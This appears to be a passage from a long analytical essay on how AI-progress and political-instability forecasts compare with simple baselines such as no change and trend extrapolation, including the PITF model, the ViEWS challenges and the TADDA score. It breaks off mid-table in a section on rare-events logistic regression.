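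The climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' lead. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it more. For 2024, experts forecast that direct air capture of carbon dioxide would reach 0.60 million tonnes a year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields may expect their own technology to move quickly, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so it gives no reason to trust alarmists over sceptics, or sceptics over alarmists.

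### Earlier records and an easier opponent

Forecasts in other contests had already underestimated progress on benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of progress on MATH and MMLU, and forecasts were again too low in a follow-up contest for 2023 organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. In that contest, the AI experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. So there is much stronger evidence that benchmark forecasts were too low in those years than there is for trusting one group over the other.

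In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) found that forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and the number of relevant publications.

In Metaculus's analysis of its wider record on AI, its forecasters comfortably beat the simple alternatives, which seems at first to contradict the 2022 tournament. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities. Metaculus scored the quantity questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every question of the form "will the value be below *x*?" It combined forecasts in two ways, using a median that weights each version of a forecast by how long it stood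 and a formula that gives more weight to people with good records.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Quantities (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted formula | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Reference forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Skill score of the median | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The reference forecast gives 50% to every event and treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. This assumes no knowledge, so it is much easier to beat than a forecast that things will stay as they are. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score for always saying 0% equals the share of events that happened. Always saying 0% would have beaten the community's score of 0.207 if no more than 13 of the 64 events had happened. The reported comparison shows that the forecasters knew something, but not whether they did better than always predicting no change.

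### The 2025 survey

A later survey allows a comparison with level persistence. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a questionnaire, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The project recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and most were fairly new to the field. Half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results.

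OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting values. In the table, level persistence uses the values after the announcement.

| Measure | Level persistence | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
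| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer than level persistence on all five benchmarks and on revenue. The margin was wide on most of them, but on SWE-bench Verified the median forecast was off by 7.1 points and level persistence by 9.2. Level persistence was much closer on public concern, which barely changed although the forecasters expected it to more than quadruple.

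Some of these successes were partly luck. The median FrontierMath forecast missed by less than one percentage point, but Epoch AI found that forecasts made before the o3 announcement were about 30% too low and those made after it about 10% too high. The overall median was accurate because it combined the two groups, and a different share of late respondents would have made it less accurate.

The large miss on Cybench seems to have had two causes. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate from the benchmark's past results. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at security contests might also be good at attacks. This second group was forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what their models could do.

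Trend persistence is harder to test on these benchmarks because most were too new to have a usable trend. FrontierMath was about a month old when its best score went from 2% to about 24%. Extending that rise in a straight line would have put the score above 100% within four months. On RE-Bench, several respondents relied on past rates of improvement, but they extrapolated differently and reached different forecasts.

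Revenue allows a better test. Many respondents who explained their forecasts assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. The survey's starting value was out of date because it included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, and two- to threefold growth from there gives $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was in the middle of that range, so the crowd was in effect extrapolating the trend. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so both the crowd and the trend were far too low. A separate group of eight forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gave a similar forecast of $16.3 billion.

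The survey also had yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Three had clear answers, and in all three cases the company raised the rating:

| Rating | Median probability | Brier score of the median | Brier score of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | 0.16 | 1 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | 0.12 | 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | 0.49 | 1 |
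| Average | | 0.26 | 1 |

The status-quo answer got the worst possible score. The forecasters did much better, but slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Neither result is strong evidence about forecasting skill, because there were only three questions, all about one company's ratings of its own models. But the results do show that the status-quo answer isn't always hard to beat. People tend to ask about AI milestones that already look achievable, and in a fast-moving field many of those are reached.

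### Panel forecasts that followed the slow trend

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. This is the length of task that the best model completes four times in five, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The table compares the median predictions, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), with three simple rules. The trend forecasts start from 1.5 hours, the baseline panelists had on 20 April.

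| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Level persistence | 1.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Trend persistence, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Trend persistence, doubling every 3.5 months | 7.9 hours |

On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Level persistence had failed within three weeks. The experts and superforecasters had done no better than the slow version of trend persistence, because their medians were almost identical to it.

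The same experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from their median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that means it would double about every two and a half to three years. The slow trend would reach eight hours in September 2027. Each group of forecasters therefore predicted a downward break in the trend, but the superforecasters' median of 2028 implied a much milder slowdown than the experts' 2030.

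Forecasters sometimes adopt trend persistence deliberately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland assumes that driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips will double every year from 0.27% at the end of 2024. This gives his median forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The expert median of 7.3% for 2027 implies that the share triples every year. Even if Mayland's medians turn out to be closer than the experts', they can't beat trend persistence, because they are the same as its forecasts.

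### A forecast revised after a month

An informed forecast can change a lot in a month. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) put the likely figure at more than 100 hours.

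Cotra had better reasons for this than one noisy estimate. METR's collection included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra also argued that long projects break down into shorter ones, so a model that can reliably handle 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working almost indefinitely.

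Most of the change comes from the choice of slope. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every seven months gives about 32 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every three and a half months gives about 87. The first forecast of 24 hours needed only one doubling in ten months, while the second is slightly above even the faster trend. The second may also be impossible to score, since Cotra thought METR might struggle to create new tasks to measure such long horizons by the end of the year.

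The 2025 survey's respondents had also raised their forecasts after o3, and their new forecasts for FrontierMath were slightly too high. A contest therefore needs to keep every dated version of a forecast and decide in advance which versions to score. Otherwise a judge could credit Cotra with her forecast of 24 hours or her forecast of 100 hours, whichever turned out closer.

### A proof that may not count until 2028

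LEAP also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of the AI-assisted proof of November 2026.

| Deadline | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median | Dan Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
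| 2027 | | | 2% |
| 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | | 80% |

Mayland explained his 2% for 2027 in the same interview. As he understood the question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to be published before the end of 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than a year before the 2027 deadline, but under those rules it can't count until late 2028 at the earliest.

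If nothing else qualifies, Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If the question had asked whether AI would help to *prove* one of the problems by the end of 2027, the same 2% would have scored 0.96. Mayland deserves credit for reading the rules carefully, and he said openly that they let him forecast close to zero. But we will learn almost nothing from his score about whether he foresaw the mathematics.

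Who did best on the 2030 question will also depend on how quickly the Clay Institute recognises a solution. It has recognised only one Millennium problem as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, and it made that award seven years after the proof was published.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if the institute recognises an AI-assisted solution by then | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Status-quo answer, 0% | 1 | 0 |
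| Experts, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A base rate would have given a forecast close to the panel's. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes began implies a chance of about 19% for another by the end of 2030. Mayland objected that most of the problems are much older than the prizes, on average about a century. One solution among seven problems in a hundred years implies less than 5%. He went well above both figures mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. That would have been mid-2026, a few months before the Riemann proof, although press reports suggested that Hassabis had a different problem in mind. Mayland also had to judge whether the remark was a serious estimate or publicity.

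### Which rule was hard to beat?

The strength of each simple rule depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | How the simple rules did |
|---|---|
| Unlikely events within a few years | The status-quo answer was hard for individuals to beat |
| Slow-moving quantities, such as public concern | Level persistence was hard to beat |
| AI benchmark scores a year ahead | Level persistence lost on all five; most had no reliable trend |
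| AI revenue a year ahead | Level persistence lost badly; trend persistence roughly matched the crowd, and both were far too low |
| Time horizons | Level persistence failed quickly; the slow version of trend persistence matched the panel's medians, but the fast version gave more than twice as much |
| AI milestones that looked within reach | The status-quo answer did very badly |

The first row relies on the Forecasting Research Institute's explanation of its overall result, since the tournament's published ranking combines all 38 questions. The last row relies on the Olympiad and three risk ratings, which the organisers chose because people found them interesting. Forecasting "no" could easily have scored well on a different set of milestones.

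For jumps, the important comparison is with trend persistence, which the forecasters have little record of beating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in fields such as computer chips but can't predict breaks in a trend. The forecasters usually didn't predict them either. Their median forecasts for revenue and time horizons stayed close to the trend, and both the forecasters and the rule missed the upward break in revenue.

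However, neither a median forecast nor a single trend line shows the range of outcomes that people thought possible. In the 2025 survey, 111 people gave a valid range for revenue that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 58% of those ranges included the actual $30.4 billion, well short of 80%, so the group was overconfident. Still, more than half of the group had treated growth far above the trend as a real possibility.

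## What did forecasters of political instability learn from losing to "no change"?

Researchers who forecast civil wars and coups have faced the same problem for years, with much more data. Such events are rare, and a country's condition last year is usually the best guide to its condition this year. But governments and aid agencies mostly want to know about turning points, so they have little use for a forecast that peaceful countries will stay peaceful and wars will go on. In one large competition, every country-level forecast scored worse than "no change" on a measure the organisers had designed to reward predicting the right direction of change.

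### A model with over 80% accuracy

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, set out to forecast political instability two years before it began. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts three kinds of event: civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, sudden shifts away from democracy or collapses of central authority, and mass killings of a communal or political group by a state. The researchers found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one year in one country) between 1955 and 2003, so a new episode began in 1.9% of country-years.

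With so few onsets, the researchers borrowed a method from the study of rare diseases. They matched each onset with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. They then looked at what all four countries had been like two years before the onset, and searched for the variables that best separated the unstable ones from the rest. This gave them 117 onsets with usable data and 351 stable cases. After testing a long list of variables, they kept four:

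| Variable | Comparison | Odds of an onset |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | partial democracy with bitterly opposed factions, against full autocracy | 37 times as high |
| Conflict nearby | armed conflict in at least four bordering states, against fewer | 22 times as high |
| Infant mortality | a country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 times as high |
| Discrimination | severe state-led discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 times as high |

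The two largest figures are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 13.5 to 101 for the first and 3.4 to 142 for the second. More complicated models, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

The model gives each country-year a risk score, and a cut-off turns the scores into yes-or-no forecasts. Goldstone and colleagues chose the cut-off that made the error rates for onsets and stable cases as close as possible. With that cut-off, the model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases, which is where the headline figure of over 80% comes from.

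### What 80% means when onsets are rare

A quarter of the cases in that comparison were onsets, but in the real world only about one country-year in fifty is. To see why this matters, we need two more measures. Recall is the share of onsets that the model warned about, which is the hit rate in Peirce's measure. Precision is the share of warnings that an onset actually followed. Suppose that a model classifies exactly 80% of onsets and 80% of stable cases correctly, and that we apply it to 1,000 country-years:

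| Onsets per 1,000 | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of "always no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 150 | 80% | 57% | 80% | 75% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 80% | 17% | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 80% | 8% | 80% | 98% |

The model distinguishes onsets from stable countries equally well in every row. Precision falls as onsets become rarer because there are more stable countries that can trigger false alarms. The model is more accurate than "always no" only in the first row, where onsets are as common as in the researchers' sample.

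Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well an analyst who had the model in 1994 would have done over the next ten years. The test covered nearly all the world's countries, and they first corrected the model for the large share of onsets in their sample. For each year, they re-estimated the model on earlier data only, ranked every country that wasn't already in an episode of instability, and counted the riskiest fifth as warnings.

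| 1995–2004 | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

Recall was 18 / 21, or 86%, and precision was 18 / 251, or 7%. The model was right in 81% of country-years, while always predicting "no" would have been right in 98.3%, almost the same as for Finley's tornadoes. The model scores higher than Finley on Peirce's measure, 0.67 against 0.52, but lower on Gilbert's corrected measure, 0.06 against 0.22. It caught a larger share of the events than Finley did, but gave about thirteen false alarms for each hit.

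The model can still be useful even though "always no" is more accurate. Instability followed 7.2% of the warnings and 0.3% of the other forecasts, so the risk was about 24 times as high after a warning. Some of the false alarms were probably early warnings. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A country that spends ten years in that group before its government falls may produce nine false alarms and one hit.

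The model is also limited because its variables change slowly. Infant mortality and regime type can mark a country as fragile for a decade but give little information about which year the trouble will start. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of conflict forecasting, which is much better at finding the places at risk than at predicting when conflict will break out.

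The ten-year test involved some hindsight. The researchers estimated the model's coefficients only from earlier years, but they had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. Four onsets that they added to the list later provide a cleaner check, and the model had put three of them in the riskiest fifth. In a larger check, *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies, explain only part of this. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time, so a model that worked on one period's crises can miss the next period's.

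### War after war and war after peace

The Task Force made its problem harder by leaving out countries already in an episode. Many conflict forecasts include them, and forecasting that a war will continue is far easier than forecasting a new one. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, argue that prevention depends mainly on forecasting new wars, for which the baseline risk is very low. A recent war is strong evidence of more violence to come, but forecasters have no such evidence for a country that has been at peace for years.

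A single score for all countries can hide this completely. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 country-years follow a year of conflict and that conflict continues in 80 of them. The other 900 follow a year of peace, and conflict breaks out in 9. One forecaster simply predicts that each country will stay as it was:

| | Cases | Conflict this year | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict last year | 100 | 80 | 80 |
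| Peace last year | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| All | 1,000 | 89 | 971 |

This forecaster has 97% accuracy, 80% precision and 90% recall, but missed all nine outbreaks and all twenty cases in which a conflict ended. Suppose a second forecaster makes the same predictions but also warns of conflict in 50 of the peaceful countries, and 6 of those warnings come true. The second forecaster catches two-thirds of the outbreaks, but has lower accuracy (93%) and precision (57%).

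The remedy is to score the two groups separately. This is fair because everyone knows each country's group when the forecasts come in. Scoring only the countries where war then broke out would create the forecaster's dilemma.

Mueller and Rauh looked for signals that appear before the first deaths. They used a program to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then fed each country's mix of topics into a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that this method made it possible to forecast the hard cases. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), a paper on forecasting conflict from news text, argues that models relying mostly on the history of violence have very little ability to catch an escalation before the trend is visible in the data.

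### The ViEWS competition

ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, is a research project that publishes monthly forecasts of political violence. In 2020 it invited other researchers to compete on the harder problem of predicting changes in the number of deaths from fighting that involved a state in Africa, by country and by square of a map grid. Teams submitted forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 before that period began, two to seven months ahead. Because six months is a short test, they also made forecasts for 2017 to 2019 as if they did not know the outcome.

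The target was the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths, with one added so that months without deaths have a value:

*y* = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the last known month + 1)

A rise from 0 deaths to 10 and a rise from 10 to 120 both give *y* = 2.4. "No change" means *y* = 0, so the competition's simplest benchmark was level persistence, a forecast that deaths would stay at their current level.

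The organisers' main measure was the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. They also wanted a score that took direction into account, since predicting a fall in violence just before a rise is worse than merely getting the size of the rise wrong. They therefore invented the targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation, or TADDA:

TADDA = |forecast − outcome| + penalty

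The penalty applies only when the forecast and outcome lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −0.048 to 0.048, which is roughly a 5% change in either direction. The penalty equals the distance from the forecast to the near edge of the band. If a team forecasts 0.5 and the outcome is −0.5, the distance between them is 1 and the penalty is 0.452, for a total of 1.452. A forecast of zero never receives the penalty, because zero lies inside the band.

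No country-level entry beat "no change" on TADDA in either period. At the grid level, a few entries beat it for some of the future months. The independent scoring committee concluded that TADDA would favour a model that rarely predicted a change, and it ranked the entries for accuracy on mean squared error alone.

### How the score pulled forecasts towards zero

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happened. Part of the explanation is that different scores reward different summaries of the same belief. Squared error rewards the mean, and most teams had built their models to minimise it. TADDA starts from absolute error, which rewards the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. In the 2017–2019 data, 72% of observed changes were exactly zero, so the median was usually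 zero even when the mean was not.

If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of no change, a 20% chance of a rise of 2 and a 10% chance of a fall of 1, the mean of their forecast is 0.3.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the mean | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0, no change | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The forecaster knows that violence is twice as likely to rise as to fall, and that the possible rise is larger than the possible fall. Forecasting the mean uses some of this knowledge and beats "no change" on squared error, but it does much worse than "no change" on TADDA, even though "no change" uses none of it.

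The direction penalty gives forecasters another reason to predict no change. Suppose deaths in a country are certain to either rise or fall by 0.5. Without the penalty, forecasting a rise of 0.5 has a lower expected error than forecasting zero as soon as a rise is more likely than a fall. With the penalty, the forecaster needs to be about 66% sure of a rise for that to hold.

Bracher and colleagues derived the general rule. A forecaster should report the median if they are less than 50% sure that violence will rise beyond the band and less than 50% sure that it will fall beyond it. Once they are more than 50% sure of a rise beyond the band, the best forecast is its edge, 0.048, however large the rise might be. The forecast should leave the band only when their confidence passes a threshold somewhere between 50% and 67%.

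Even then it stays low. Moving a forecast up slightly increases the error if the outcome is below it, reduces the error if the outcome is above it, and increases the penalty if violence falls. These effects balance where the chance of an outcome below the forecast is

(1 − chance of a fall beyond the band) / 2

With a 20% chance of a fall, the best forecast is therefore the 40th percentile of the forecaster's beliefs instead of the 50th. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster sees a 62% chance of a rise beyond the band, and their beliefs have a median of 0.120 and a mean of 0.167. The best forecast under TADDA is 0.060, and reporting zero is slightly better than reporting the mean.

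To see whether this mattered in practice, Bracher and colleagues built a very simple model. For each country, it treats the death tolls of the last nine months as nine equally likely values for the future. They took two forecasts from this distribution, its mean and the value that is best under TADDA, and compared them with "no change" and with the ViEWS ensemble, a weighted average of the competition entries. The results are for countries in 2017 to 2019:

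| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| ViEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Nine-month model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine-month model, adjusted for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The ensemble's squared error is 30% lower than that of "no change", but its TADDA score is about 3% worse. The ranking of the two nine-month forecasts also flips between the two scores, although both forecasts come from the same beliefs about the future. The adjusted version shows that it was possible to beat "no change" on TADDA, at least for someone who knew to optimize for it. So the teams lost to "no change" mostly because the score didn't match what they had tried to predict.

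However, the table also shows that the nine-month model, which uses only each country's recent death tolls, achieved 93% of the ensemble's improvement over "no change" on squared error. It did slightly better than the ensemble on forecasts up to four months ahead and worse on those five to seven months ahead. The teams' extra data and methods therefore helped mainly at longer range, where recent history is a weaker guide.

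The organisers later introduced a second version of TADDA, which also penalises a forecast inside the band when violence moves outside it. Under this version, very different beliefs can still lead to the same forecast. According to the rule that Bracher and colleagues derived for it, a forecaster who sees no chance of a fall should report the edge of the band, a 5% increase, whenever they put the probability of a rise between one-third and two-thirds. Bracher and colleagues suggest telling forecasters in advance exactly which summary of their beliefs to report, or scoring direction separately by asking for the probability of a rise and using the Brier score. A third option is to ask for the whole distribution.

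Squared error also caused difficulties, because the teams' scores depended heavily on a few countries. Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique dominated the changes in violence in the six future months, and war in Ethiopia's Tigray region caused more than 1,300 deaths in a single month. The longer 2017–2019 test was a useful check, and the entries ranked fairly similarly in both periods.

### Asking for whole distributions

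The next contest took the third option. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that a single-number forecast is least informative when early warning would help most, before large-scale violence in a place that has seen little of it. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120. For most such places the best single forecast is close to zero, and 87% of all country-months had no deaths.

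Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. For every country and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls, and the spread of these values showed how likely the team considered each outcome. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which is calculated from the whole distribution. The true test ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and teams could use data only up to April 2024. The organisers also asked for forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to October of the year before. They announced the scores in 2023 and published a description of the entries in July 2024, to serve the same purpose as a plan that scientists register before an experiment.

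Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, give country-level results for 2018 to 2023. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, which looks for similar sequences in past conflicts | 44.9 |
| Observed Markov model, which tracks moves between peace, escalation, war and de-escalation | 45.9 |
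| ConflictForecast, which combines past violence with news topics | 47.5 |
| *Simple rule:* the country's own last 12 months | 49.4 |
| *Simple rule:* random months from any country in the last 20 years | 56.2 |
| *Simple rule:* zero deaths everywhere | 56.8 |
| *Simple rule:* the last known value, with a narrow spread | 158.2 |

The best entry's skill score is 0.72 against the last known value, 0.21 against a forecast of zero deaths and 0.09 against the country's last 12 months. All three rules assume that nothing new will happen, and a team could accurately report any of these scores. The last known value did so badly because it copies a single month over the whole next year. If that month was unusually deadly, the forecast is far off in all twelve months. The 12-month rule uses the same kind of information but includes the variation between months, so it doesn't predict a single exact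 toll.

Six of the 16 country-level models beat the 12-month rule on the main score. Only ConflictForecast and Randahl and Vegelius's own observed Markov model beat all four simple rules on all three of the contest's measures. ConflictForecast uses the same kind of newspaper topics as Mueller and Rauh's earlier work, so its result is some further evidence that news can improve on forecasts based only on past violence. However, it beat the 12-month rule by only about 4%.

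The teams did worse in the live test. In February 2025, with the contest still running, PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that simple rules of this kind, which the organisers call "Conflictology", led for both countries and grid squares. The country rule uses the last 12 months, and the grid rule also uses neighbouring squares. The observed Markov model was close behind. A statistical model came third, although it had scored 132 in the 2018–2023 test, nearly three times as high as the best entry. A change that large suggests that a few months of results can't rank the models reliably, even when the sample includes every country.

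The organisers added the Conflictology rule on the scoring committee's recommendation after the contest had begun, so they didn't count it as an official benchmark. Without it, the complicated models would have looked more successful. One team had entered essentially the same idea from the start, choosing the number of past months separately for each country.

On the grid, Conflictology's leading rival was a set of models built by Mittermaier and colleagues. In their own evaluation of 2018 to 2023, the models beat the simple rules on nearly every comparison, but by tiny margins. Fewer than 0.4% of grid squares have any deaths in an average month, so almost all of the average score comes from squares where every sensible forecast is near zero. The researchers simulated forecasts of known quality and found that small differences in the score probably reflected sizeable differences in performance.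 When they ranked the models by country, theirs did worse than the simple rules in countries without violence and clearly better in country-years with some violence. But the country-years in the second comparison were selected by their outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies there too.

### One frontier instead of 160 countries

Several of these lessons apply to AI. When a contest asks about departures from the trend, the data resemble the ViEWS data, with many values near zero and an occasional large one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that the best model will be exactly on trend in a year and a 30% chance that it will be 12 months ahead. Under absolute error, a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 3.6 months, while a forecast of the mean, which is 3.6 months ahead of trend, has an expected penalty of 5.0 months. A contest that scored forecasts this way would reward its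 best-informed participants for predicting no jump.

AI forecasters could also adapt the Conflictology rule by extending the trend and spreading the forecast around it according to how far similar extensions have missed in the past. This is a fairer benchmark than the trend line alone because it gives some probability to jumps of the size that have already happened. To beat it, a forecaster has to know something about when a jump is coming, or about a jump larger than any so far.

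The main difference between forecasting political instability and forecasting AI capability is the amount of data. The Task Force could observe about 160 countries at once, and after ten years it had 21 onsets to judge its model by. AI has one frontier, and the Epoch Capabilities Index shows one clear break in a little under five years. At that rate, 21 breaks would take about a century. The ViEWS grid has over 13,000 squares to score every month, and even its scores were hard to interpret.

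The Task Force's method also relied on comparing a country that collapsed with three similar countries in the same region that did not collapse at that time. AI forecasters have no equivalent comparison, because there was no second AI frontier that went without reasoning models in 2024. Following several labs or many benchmarks gives more observations, but a single advance can affect all of them because labs copy each other's methods and use similar chips. Neighbouring countries affect each other too, but there are enough distant countries that a war in one region doesn't decide the whole test.

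Countries also return to earlier conditions, so the observed Markov model can estimate how often peace turns into war from many past cases. The AI frontier doesn't return to an earlier state, and its sources of progress change. Reinforcement learning contributed much to the 2024 break, while the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 came from pretraining. Bowlsby and colleagues found that changing causes weakened a model fitted to more than a hundred onsets, so there is even less reason to expect a model fitted to one or two AI jumps to predict the next.

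## Can corrections for rare events produce better probabilities?

A forecaster who can't tell when the next jump will come still has to put a probability on it. Political scientists usually estimate such probabilities with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the predictors:

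ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The intercept *b*₀ sets the general level of risk, and each slope sets how much a predictor raises or lowers it. With an intercept of −3.89 and one yes-or-no predictor with a slope of 1.39, the probability is 2% when the predictor is no and about 7.5% when it is yes. Researchers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable.

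*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) identifies two reasons why logistic regression can give the wrong probabilities for rare events. Researchers often collect samples in which events are far more common than in reality, which makes the probabilities too high. They also often have very few events to learn from, which tends to make the probabilities too low.

### Samples with too many events

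King and Zeng's data on war contained 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Most of the others were pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other. A researcher adding a new variable can save up to 99% of the data collection cost by collecting it for every war and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. Collecting it for more than two to five peaceful pairs per war is rarely worth the effort.

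The slopes from such a sample are still sound, but the intercept reflects how common events are in the sample instead of in the world. If τ is the true share of events and *s* is their share of the sample, the correction is:

corrected *b*₀ = *b*₀ − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (*s* / (1 − *s*))]

Suppose that half the sample are events and the true rate is 2%. The correction is then ln 49, or about 3.89, and subtracting it from the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by 49:

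| Raw probability | Raw odds | Odds divided by 49 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.082 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.388 | 28% |

The correction doesn't change how the cases rank, but it needs the true rate of the event, which has to come from outside the sample. That rate is easy to find for wars because historians have lists of them.

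Researchers can instead weight the data. In this example, they would count each event as 0.04 of a case and each non-event as 1.96 cases. Weighting works better when the model has the wrong form, but the usual formula for its margins of error is very inaccurate.

### What changed in the state failure forecasts

The Political Instability Task Force, then called the State Failure Task Force, had used an enriched sample in the 1990s and published its probabilities without this correction. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, concluded that the probabilities were too large and the claims about forecasting performance exaggerated. King (2005), in *State Failure*, a blog post, gives two of the forecasts, and the article gives the cut-off above which the Task Force predicted failure:

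| | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
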